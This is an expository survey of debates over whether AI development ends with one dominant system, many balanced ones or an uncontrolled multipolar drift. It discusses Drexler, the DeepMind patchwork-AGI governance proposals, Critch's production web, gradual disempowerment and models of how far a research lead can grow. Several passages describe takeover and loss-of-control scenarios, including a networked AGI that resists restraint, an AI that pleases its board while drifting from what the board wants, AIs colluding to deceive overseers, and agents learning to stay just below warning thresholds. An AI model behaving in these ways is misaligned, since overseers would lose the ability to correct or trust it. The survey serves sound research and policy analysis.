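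Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan. One service asks the doctors what they need, a second suggests designs, a third trains a model, and a fourth tests it. Others monitor the finished product and collect complaints. Improvements to the training service make every later product better, so each advance helps produce the next, as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. But none of these services rewrites itself, and a different firm might supply each one. Peter McCluskey, who commented on the report, wrote that Drexler's proposal removes the "self-" from recursive self-improvement.

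Drexler accepted that someone might eventually build an agent that redesigns itself, and that doing so would become easier. But he argued that the world would probably have superintelligent services by then, so such an agent would offer little that people could not already get. It would also struggle to dominate because its opponents would have tools of similar power, whereas the leading project in Bostrom's scenario faces rivals whose AI has barely passed human level.

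Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) welcomed the report and quoted three of its critics. One of them, Rohin Shah, agreed that services would probably come first, but expected a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In image recognition and language processing, training one system on a whole task had worked better than joining hand-designed parts. Another critic thought that many complex tasks do not divide neatly, and that services needing similar abilities would be more efficient as one system. McCluskey worried that if people have to check each part of a plan to cure cancer, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from an agent working alone, which could tempt someone to use the agent.

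Customers also want different things from AI. Services may be enough for a hospital with a specific problem, but an investor who wants an AI to find any way of making money, with little supervision, has a reason to pay for an agent with a much broader task.

Hanson answered the efficiency objection with evidence about firms. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, but most scholars today don't think that unregulated firms would become huge. Firms tend to make something themselves if the work needs close coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and to buy it from others if not. Hanson expected the same considerations to limit how many tasks one AI system takes on. He thought critics were too impressed by the apparent lack of structure in current machine learning, and that systems of much wider scope would need a lot more structure.

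The comparison with firms is useful but may not hold for AI. Firms stop growing partly because managers cannot know everything that happens below them, and because employees have interests of their own. An AI firm might copy its best manager thousands of times and process reports from every worker. If so, large organisations could become more efficient than they have been.

One language model can now do many of the tasks for which Drexler imagined separate services, although developers often package it as many agents with different tools and instructions. Drexler has since written that his abstract account still fits quite well, even though the technology turned out very different from anything he anticipated.

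### A network that adds up to general intelligence

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind took the idea further in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, and suggest that it may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. Under this "patchwork AGI hypothesis", agents would pass tasks to whichever other agent had the right skill or tool, sometimes for payment, and the network could do what no single agent could.

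Their example is a financial report on a company. Agent A coordinates the work, B can search for information, C reads documents, and D runs code. Some invented figures show what each one contributes:

1. A breaks the request into parts and asks B for market news and the company's filings.
2. B finds three annual filings and a story about a competitor cutting its prices.
3. C extracts the figures from the filings. Revenue was $200 million, $220 million and $242 million, and profit was $20 million, $19.8 million and $19.36 million.
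4. D calculates that revenue grew by 10% a year while the profit margin fell from 10% to 9% and then 8%.
5. A combines the results and writes that sales are growing but that price competition may be reducing profits.

None of the four could have written the report alone. B cannot calculate the trend, and D has no filings to work from. The network could gain abilities by adding agents, and some members could be people hired for narrow or physical jobs. To work together like this, agents from different companies need common standards for exchanging requests and results. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards might matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

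People who think many systems will stay in balance expect cost to encourage specialisation. Suppose a business has 1,000 tasks, a leading general model charges $1 for each, and specialists can do 900 of them for five cents each. Using the general model for everything costs $1,000. Sending those 900 tasks to specialists and the rest to the general model costs $145 ($45 plus $100). Even if the general model became much cheaper, a specialist might still undercut it.

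Specialists may also be more accurate. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a single model that learns many kinds of task with a set of specialists and a router that sends each task to the right one. Their formulas, leaving out constants, are

single model's error ≈ N^(−1/D)

specialists' error ≈ K × N^(−1/d)

N is the number of training examples, and K is the number of kinds of task. D is the number of dimensions (roughly, independent features) in the whole problem, and d is the number in the most complex single task. The results below use K = 10, D = 20 and d = 5.

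| Training examples | Single model's error | Specialists' error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.16 |

With these numbers, the specialists do worse than the single model below about 4.6 million examples and increasingly better above that. However, the comparison assumes that the router makes no mistakes and that the single model cannot discover how the tasks differ, though large models may well do so. Some large models also contain their own router and specialised sub-networks, a design called a mixture of experts, so a company could get some of the benefits of specialisation within one product.

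### How to govern such a network

Tomašev and colleagues think a network of agents might be easier to control than a single AGI, because regulators could watch the agents' transactions without understanding how an opaque system works internally. They propose a market for agents with four layers of protection: rules for trading, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and outside regulation.

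In such a market, the four agents writing the financial report would each have a digital identity tied to a verified legal owner and a registered role that limited what it could do. D, which runs code, would have to go through a monitored gateway to call an agent with access to data. For a high-stakes task, it might also have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If the report contained a false profit figure, a tamper-proof log would let investigators trace the error from A's summary back through D's calculation to C's reading of the filing.

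Other measures would apply to the whole network. Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading after a sudden surge in activity. Agents would pay for harm they caused others, for example through a high fee for adding nearly duplicate material to a shared database. Overseers would look for groups of agents that were becoming a permanent "intelligence core", and would keep some warning thresholds secret so that agents could not learn to stay just below them.

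The proposal is largely untested, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to reckless ones. There may be too many transactions for people to approve, and a capable system might manipulate the people who try. The market is useful only if it can affect the outside world, but every connection to that world is also a possible way out. Regulators may also see no transactions at all if one company runs all four agents on its own computers.

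### Why several powers might be safer

Some people favour a multipolar outcome because a unipolar one creates a single point of failure. If one system controls everything and has bad goals, nobody can correct it, so its makers have to get its goals right the first time. With many systems of similar strength, people could learn from a failure in one and build better ones. Developers of language models have already learned a great deal this way, since much of the safety research done before these models existed does not obviously apply to them.

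Computer security offers a small-scale precedent. The seL4 microkernel, a small program at the core of an operating system, gives each component access only to what it needs, so an intruder who breaks into one component does not automatically gain access to the rest. Similarly, a society can have some criminals without being controlled by them. A dangerous AI might also be containable if most other systems were well behaved and defence was not much harder than attack.

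Having several powers could also reduce the pressure to rush. A company that expects the first AGI to control the world has a strong reason to skip safety work that would delay it by a few months. If arriving second only means losing some customers, it can accept the delay. AIs of unrelated design could also check one another's work, with less risk that they would secretly cooperate to deceive people. In a conflict between two evenly matched superintelligences, even much weaker humans might be able to decide which one won.

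These benefits depend on the systems being different. Suppose each of five AI inspectors misses a certain kind of fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases, but if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, they all miss it once in ten. More systems also mean more chances that one of them is dangerous, and competition might push even well-designed systems to neglect human interests.

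### Who owns the specialists

The weakest step in this position is the inference that many systems will mean many separate powers. Like the million copies of one model, a hundred specialised services can amount to one power if a single company owns most of them and directs them together. Hanson's and Drexler's arguments give reasons to think it less likely that one machine will do everything, but they don't rule out one owner buying many machines.

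Specialists also may not earn most of the money. In the 1,000-task example, the general model did 10% of the tasks but received $100 of the $145 spent, or about 69%. If only one company could handle the hardest tasks, it might become very powerful even if its competitors did most of the tasks.

Orchestration, agent A's job in the financial report, could be even more valuable. Suppose a client pays $10 for the report, and competition among many suppliers has driven the price of search, document reading and calculation down to $1 each. A keeps $7, minus its own costs. It also sees all the information, decides which suppliers get work, and can replace any of them. If clients could easily switch to another orchestrator, competition would push A's share down too. But if A had exclusive data, or if clients had built their businesses around it, the many specialists below it would not limit its power.

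Tomašev and colleagues' hypothesis is compatible with a unipolar outcome, because the network itself could also become a single power. They point out that agents can form groups that act as one, as companies do, and that this may be easier for agents that are copies of the same model. They also think a better orchestrator could suddenly turn a loose network into a patchwork AGI, which might outcompete the rest of the market and resist attempts to restrain it.

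People who expect or favour many systems have some answers to this. Hanson recommends removing policies that encourage large technology firms. These include taxes and regulations that apply to trade between companies but not within them, and the fixed costs of complying with regulation, which large firms can bear more easily. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents might find and hire one another without a central orchestrator. They also propose limits on how much power and computing any agent, orchestrator or owner can accumulate within the market, including taxes on dangerous concentrations.

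Enforcing those limits would require bodies with authority over every agent in the market to issue identities, keep the logs and stop trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself could capture these bodies. Whoever controlled the bodies could disable the safeguards or use them against everyone else.

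## The case that many systems remain but nobody is in control

Many AI systems might survive, with none able to dominate the rest, while competition among them leads to a future that no person or machine chose. People who hold this view think that those who predict a single winner or a balance overlook what matters most by focusing on how many powerful systems there will be and how strong each will become.

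*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Someone can have control at one level and lack it at another. A fishing captain may have complete control of her boat while nobody controls the size of the fish stock, which shrinks because every captain catches as much as she can. The paper also points out that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. Nobody is in control, in this sense, when no person, company, government or AI can choose an overall direction for events and reliably bring it about, even if each runs its own affairs well.

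### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the name "robust agent-agnostic process" to any process that tends to play out no matter which agents carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead and the group still arrives. Critch added that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere is sometimes easier than persuading one member to leave.

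He thought economic competition could work in the same way. In his story, researchers publish a method for building software that can plan and use ordinary language. Rival technology companies turn it into management assistants, which study a firm's cash flow and staff and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Firms that hold back start to lose business, so the software spreads through almost every industry.

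The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with one another. They include builders, utilities, materials suppliers and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything, so the group can keep going without buying from outsiders. Critch called this group the production web. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years machines replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

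For a while people enjoy very cheap goods. Banks run by humans are too slow for the web's firms, which switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the records they relied on. Board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Nobody can win an antitrust case against the companies, because the legal test is whether consumers are getting a good deal, and they are. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

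Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or become less important. Every version ends the same way, but Critch wrote them all, so the shared ending illustrates his idea and isn't evidence for it.

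An example shows why fixing one firm would not help. Suppose that of 100 firms of equal size, 99 let AI make their decisions and grow by 10% a year, while one keeps people in charge and grows by 2%. After 20 years, the human-run firm's share of the market has fallen from 1% to about 0.2%, and the AI-run firms hold the rest. If a court had shut down one of the AI-run firms, the others would have taken its customers. But if a rule had slowed all 100 firms equally, none would have lost ground by complying. Critch therefore wanted people to work on reducing competitive pressure as well as on making each AI system care about human survival.

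### Christiano's objection and Critch's answer

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano argued that the story works only if the AI managers have stopped serving their owners. A firm run by an aligned AI, one that wanted what the owners wanted, would also automate everything, join the same network of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals. Competition would force the firm to produce a lot, but the AI could still choose what to do with the proceeds. If food and water were running out, it would work hard to secure them for its owners, and it would warn the board long before then.

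Christiano thought that looking after people would cost a firm very little. If most owners reinvested 99% of their wealth, while one reinvested 95% and spent the rest, he estimated that that owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The owner would still be about 5,000 times richer than at the start. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share falls less, by about 31%.

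Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that meets its board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on oversight, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may prevent them from doing so. Small errors then build up. An AI that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time has about a 37% chance of making 10,000 decisions without a mistake, and practically no chance of making a million.

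Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its board happy day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. The disagreement is partly about how to use that word, but their numbers also measure different costs. Christiano's 5% is the cost of spending money on people. The careful firm among the 100 bears the cost of having people make its decisions, which could be far higher. If owners can trust an AI without supervising it, they pay only the first cost. Otherwise they have to choose between losing business and losing control, as Critch feared.

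Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when a culture that cared only about power might gain advantages too small to alarm regulators but large enough to add up. He also expected the parts of rival organisations focused on production to cooperate with one another better than the organisations themselves did. Christiano asked for a concrete example, since a firm that gave its discoveries to foreign competitors would lose money and shrink. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. This example does not explain why they would turn against their owners, so Christiano's objection looks strong on this point.

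Another participant doubted that governments would let things go so far, because a handful of them could force companies to slow down and, if their AI advisers were honest, leaders would know they were heading for their own deaths. Critch still put the chance of a race between cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

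### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) agrees with Critch that aligning each AI with its own user is not enough to prevent conflict when the users want different things. It uses "conflict" for any case in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Overfishing is a conflict in this sense even if no captain threatens another, and so is the production web as Critch understood it.

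Agents can also fail when they all have the same goal, a failure that Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old language model, to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian ones. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the researchers trained the copies on conflicting rules, the result is weak evidence of how often real systems would have this problem.

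The remaining type, collusion, happens when agents cooperate although the public needs them to compete. For example, the programs that set prices at two petrol stations might each learn that the other always matches a price cut, and keep prices high without being told to. Hammond and colleagues include the German petrol market among their case studies.

### Why institutions have served people

Critch's story is about companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument that also covers governments and culture, and does not require any AI to seek power. It argues that people keep institutions on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, for example, and they supply the work and thought that institutions need to function. The second is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state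 without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. Firms supply goods such as coffee because people have money to buy them, and people have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does the work instead, people may have less to spend, which would give firms less reason to make what people want.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government raises $80 of every $100 of its revenue from its citizens' work. A strike that halves that work costs it $40. If AI companies' profits later provide $90 and citizens' work only $10, the same strike costs $5. A government with automated police would also have fewer officers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive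 to their citizens. This is their best historical evidence, but it is mixed. Norway has remained a democracy through half a century of large oil revenues, though it was one before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, an ideology could keep spreading even while it harmed everyone who believed it.

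Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer than they are now but have less and less say in where the economy and the state are going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### How the loss spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to make up for a failing one moves the problem without solving it. If people lose their wages, for example, the government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People would have money again, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. If voters then demanded more power over the government, AI-made media would have more influence on its policies, through what it had persuaded voters to believe.

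Companies can also use strength in one area to gain influence in another. The tobacco industry spent money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies have a similar reason to oppose rules that would limit their profits, and each success would leave them with more money for the next campaign. A country that limited AI anyway might keep its institutions responsive but become poorer and weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them together.

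They quote a much gloomier estimate from 2024, when Critch thought there was a 50% chance that humanity would go extinct as a result of gradually handing over the Earth to AI. Neither this figure nor his earlier one comes from a model, so the change mainly shows how much more worried he had become.

### Who would still own everything

The most detailed objections are in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, whose essay on outgrowing the world supports the case for a single winner. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition among cheap copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. The owners can also have AIs invest for them,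 so they need not fall behind. Most people own little capital and might lose nearly all their influence, but power would then be concentrated in other humans.

Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control by accident. If they had solved alignment, truthful AI advisers could tell them where events were heading, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that a world in which every human loses power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Because the process would be gradual, he expects people to understand it better and respond more effectively once it has begun.

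Kulveit replied that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king once had much control over the money and now has almost none, although officials still collect it in his name. Kulveit expects an AI that works for a government to serve the institution more than its leader. He also thinks owners of capital would need that institution to protect their property. Other participants objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed one and drove out another, so the history may fit a violent takeover better.

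One of Kulveit's co-authors gave a different reason why leaders might fail to stop the process. Even when an agreement would benefit everyone, they may have no obvious way to divide the gains. Some leaders might also knowingly agree to let an AI take over later in exchange for a century of wealth and power first, which would pressure the rest to do the same.

Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling somewhat misaligned systems that flatter their users. In this scenario, people come to believe that it is fine for AIs to use resources as they please, and they treat anyone who warns them as an enemy. This version still requires some misalignment, but no AI in it tries to seize power.

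The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out organised resistance. He argues that they include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. People also act on what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank is failing causes a run that makes it fail. Fear of losing power to AI might likewise start a major political conflict long before AI could take over. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but mainly to explain how automated surveillance and policing could defeat them. That answer is weaker for the early stages, when the state still needs human workers and police.

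### What would count against this view

The three positions differ on who could change the course of events. If one system pulls ahead, whoever controls it could do so, or the system itself could if nobody controls it. If many systems stay in balance, each limits what the others can do, and people can use that rivalry to protect themselves. According to the third position, the systems may keep one another from dominating, but the same rivalry prevents any of them from slowing down. The result could be a game-theoretic equilibrium, even if every firm and country would prefer a different world.

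People could lose relative power even as their incomes rise, so prosperity would not refute this view. Davidson also expects labour's share of income to fall, so a fall would not be enough to confirm it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other measures, including the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision and how well democratic processes still influence policy.

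The strongest evidence against the third position would come from places where AI already did most of the work. Suppose voters in several competing countries demanded limits on a profitable use of AI, their governments imposed them, and the limits held for many years without those countries falling behind. This would show that people could change course despite competition, even without the bargaining power their labour used to give them. It would also count against the claim that nobody was in control if a few owners could still reliably direct what AI-run companies did with their profits, though most people might be no better off.

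## Whether a lead in AI research widens or leaks away

A laboratory with the best AI can use it to build a better one, while its rivals copy whatever they can see, buy or steal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought this improvement could outpace the copying and make a small lead overwhelming. Hanson thought advances would usually spread fast enough to keep competitors close together. A new mathematical model covers both processes, and an outside group has estimated how much AI speeds up research inside one leading laboratory.

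### When research amplifies itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when one improvement in AI leads to ever larger ones. He models a whole research organisation, including its staff, computers and testing procedures, so the AI does not have to work alone. He compares the recursive gain with the hardening rate. The recursive gain is how much an advance in AI raises the productivity of later research, after losses in testing and integration. The hardening rate is how much harder the same advance makes further progress, since the easiest discoveries tend to come first.

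Dividing the gain by the hardening rate gives a reproduction number, R, much like the one epidemiologists use. Research amplifies itself if R is above 1, just as an epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person. If R is below 1, the effects of each improvement fade.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a 1% fall in the cost of research tasks would make later research 3% more productive if none of the gain were lost. Half of it is lost at first, leaving 1.5%, while the same step makes further progress 2% harder. R, the ratio of the two, is therefore 0.75. As the organisation gets better at using its AI's work, R rises to about 1.06 by the time progress is a fifth of the way to the limit of current methods. By the halfway point, where Burtsev places AGI, R has fallen back to about 0.75 because the remaining discoveries are much harder.

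Fast progress is poor evidence of self-amplification. A laboratory that doubles its spending may advance much faster, but it also runs into the harder problems sooner, so R stays the same. The speed of self-amplification also depends on how long an improvement takes to produce a better research system. If R is 1.1 and this delay is half a year, the effects of a discovery can grow by at most 10% every half-year, however many computers the laboratory buys.

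With a larger recursive gain, Burtsev's model can reproduce something like Bostrom's timetable. In his fastest scenario, AGI arrives after 4.5 years and superintelligence less than half a year later. A rival on the same path but six months behind would still be short of AGI when the leader reached superintelligence. But the leader would then slow as it approached the limit of its methods, and the rival could catch up unless the leader had found new methods or already used its advantage.

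### Two laboratories

For several laboratories, Burtsev arranges the gains in a matrix, K. Each diagonal entry is the gain a laboratory produces for itself. The other entries are gains that pass from one laboratory to another, for example through publications, shared software or staff moves. He divides each entry by the hardening rate at the laboratory that receives the gain. The group's research amplifies itself if the largest eigenvalue of K is above 1.

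After a discovery, the laboratories' gains in each round of research determine their gains in the next. After enough rounds, the gains settle into fixed proportions, and every later round multiplies all of them by the same number, which is the largest eigenvalue.

Two invented cases show why its size does not determine who benefits. Both assume that the laboratories work at equal rates and that gains pass between them without delay. In the balanced case, K = [0.8, 0.3; 0.3, 0.8], so each laboratory turns a gain of 1 into 0.8 for itself and 0.3 for the other. In the lopsided case, K = [1.10, 0.05; 0.05, 0.60], so laboratory A can amplify its own gains but B cannot, and little passes between them. Suppose A makes a discovery worth 1.

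| Round | A, balanced case | B, balanced case | A, lopsided case | B, lopsided case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.69 | 0.27 |

The largest eigenvalue is 1.10 in the balanced case and about 1.105 in the lopsided one, so the total gain grows at almost the same rate in both. But in the balanced case the laboratories end up with equal shares of the gain, even though neither could have kept it growing alone. In the lopsided case A ends up with about 91% of the gain, and even if B had made the discovery, A would have about 89% after ten rounds.

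Research can therefore amplify itself without making any laboratory dominant. To know whether a lead will widen, we need the individual entries of K, especially how much research passes between laboratories compared with how much each produces for itself.

### Burtsev's three scenarios

Burtsev also simulated three ways of organising AI research, counting the years from 2026 until the first participant reaches AGI and then superintelligence.

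| Scenario | Gains within and between participants | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | The leader starts exactly at 1 on its own; little passes between laboratories | Normal | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open ecosystem | All start below 1 on their own; a lot passes between them | 20% below normal | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
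| Global competition | All start below 1 on their own; exchange between blocs is weaker and uneven | 20% above normal | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The open ecosystem gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest, in about 2.8 years, despite putting in the least effort. Its participants keep improving on one another's work. The closed laboratories take about 6.1 years, and the gaps between them gradually widen because each depends mainly on its own gains.

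Burtsev warns that all the parameters in these scenarios are illustrative. He chose the baseline so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without any feedback, and no existing study separately measures the recursive gain, the losses or the hardening rate. The dates are therefore not forecasts. But the simulation does show that a group of laboratories can accelerate together, a possibility people tend to overlook when they imagine a runaway loop inside a single laboratory.

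### Diminishing returns to computing

Even without copying, a rich laboratory may find that it gets less and less for its money. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models. They measure a language model by its loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting human text. They use the formula

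loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. No amount of computing can remove the 1.7, and ten times as much computing removes only about 30% of the rest.

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a leader whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year, and a small developer who always spends $1,000. Both get chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar each year and algorithms that make each operation go 2.8 times as far. Their formula gives these results:

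| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The difference between the leader and the small developer peaks after a little more than three years. By then the leader has made most of the improvement the formula allows, while better chips and algorithms keep moving the small developer along the same curve.

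This result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone gets the better algorithms. If the leader kept them all to itself and the small developer gained only from better chips, the difference after ten years would be about 0.49 instead of 0.09. The model therefore largely assumes that better algorithms spread, which people who predict a single winner doubt. It also assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate, whereas in Burtsev's model a laboratory with better AI finds better algorithms faster.

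Loss may also be a poor measure of a lead. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that developers now train models through trial and error and on material that other models produce, so the models can learn things that are not in any collection of human text. They point out that an opponent could look for situations in which a slightly weaker model fails. Small differences in reliability also add up over long tasks, as the errors of Critch's automated chief executive did. A system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time is about two and a half times as likely to finish 100 steps without a mistake as one that is right 99% of the time.

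The evidence is mixed. On a general knowledge test, models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens (pieces of text) had come much closer to the best models. But the gap in training budgets, estimated roughly from the size of openly available models, seemed to be constant or growing, and the data were inconclusive. A small firm can cheaply rent a system that a rich laboratory trained, but this does not give the firm the ability to build one or control of the next system.

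Access to existing AI abilities is getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. A later issue, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), describes an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The model broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Until recently, this took considerable time and expertise, or special access to the most advanced models.

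Better data on loss may soon be available. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, by late November 2026 OpenAI had shared how the perplexity of its models (another way of expressing loss) had improved over time, and had called on other developers to do the same. If they did, outsiders could see whether the laboratories were converging in loss, the measure that Gundlach and colleagues use.

### How long leads have lasted

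Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

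Some of these changes were between models from the same laboratory. The website Globaia, using Epoch's data, counts 12 times when the record passed from one laboratory to another. That is still a lot of turnover, though Globaia is a less reliable source than Epoch.

The contest was just as close in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, set a new record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable also took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index run by the company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Within ten days, Google and OpenAI had released new flagship models, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

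Frequent changes in which laboratory has the best released model are weaker evidence of a close race than they seem, because they depend on when laboratories release their models. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, both improve by 1.25 points a month, and A is always two months ahead. Each releases a model every six months, with B's releases halfway between A's. Each new model is then the best available when it is released, so the leader changes every three months even though A's research is always ahead.

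| Month | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 100 |
| 3 | B | 101.25 |
| 6 | A | 107.5 |
| 9 | B | 108.75 |

First place changes hands every three months, although B never catches up. A two-month lead is short compared with Bostrom's examples, but the same thing would happen with any lead shorter than three months.

The size of the leader's advantage is more informative than how often the leader changes. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the most capable open-weight models were on average four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones. A leader that depended on keeping the public far behind would have had only about four months to use its advantage.

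Every model to reach the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a lag ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. An American laboratory may therefore lose the top place within weeks while the United States keeps its lead for years.

Some earlier figures made the American lead look more fragile. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine to two per cent in 13 months, and argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules. But a percentage gap can shrink just because the leader is approaching the maximum score on a test. A seven-month lag still leaves the United States ahead, though that lead is not decisive by itself.

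### The pace of research inside Anthropic

If AI were making research much faster at one laboratory, past lags might be a poor guide to future ones. Until recently, Anthropic publicly denied that AI had doubled its pace, writing in an August 2026 report that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2.

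METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, read the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa adds that, by METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, which most people would call "about 2" rather than "less than 2".

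METR's staff also worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks on a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

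The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Human researchers still direct the work and use AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working entirely on its own would soon contribute more.

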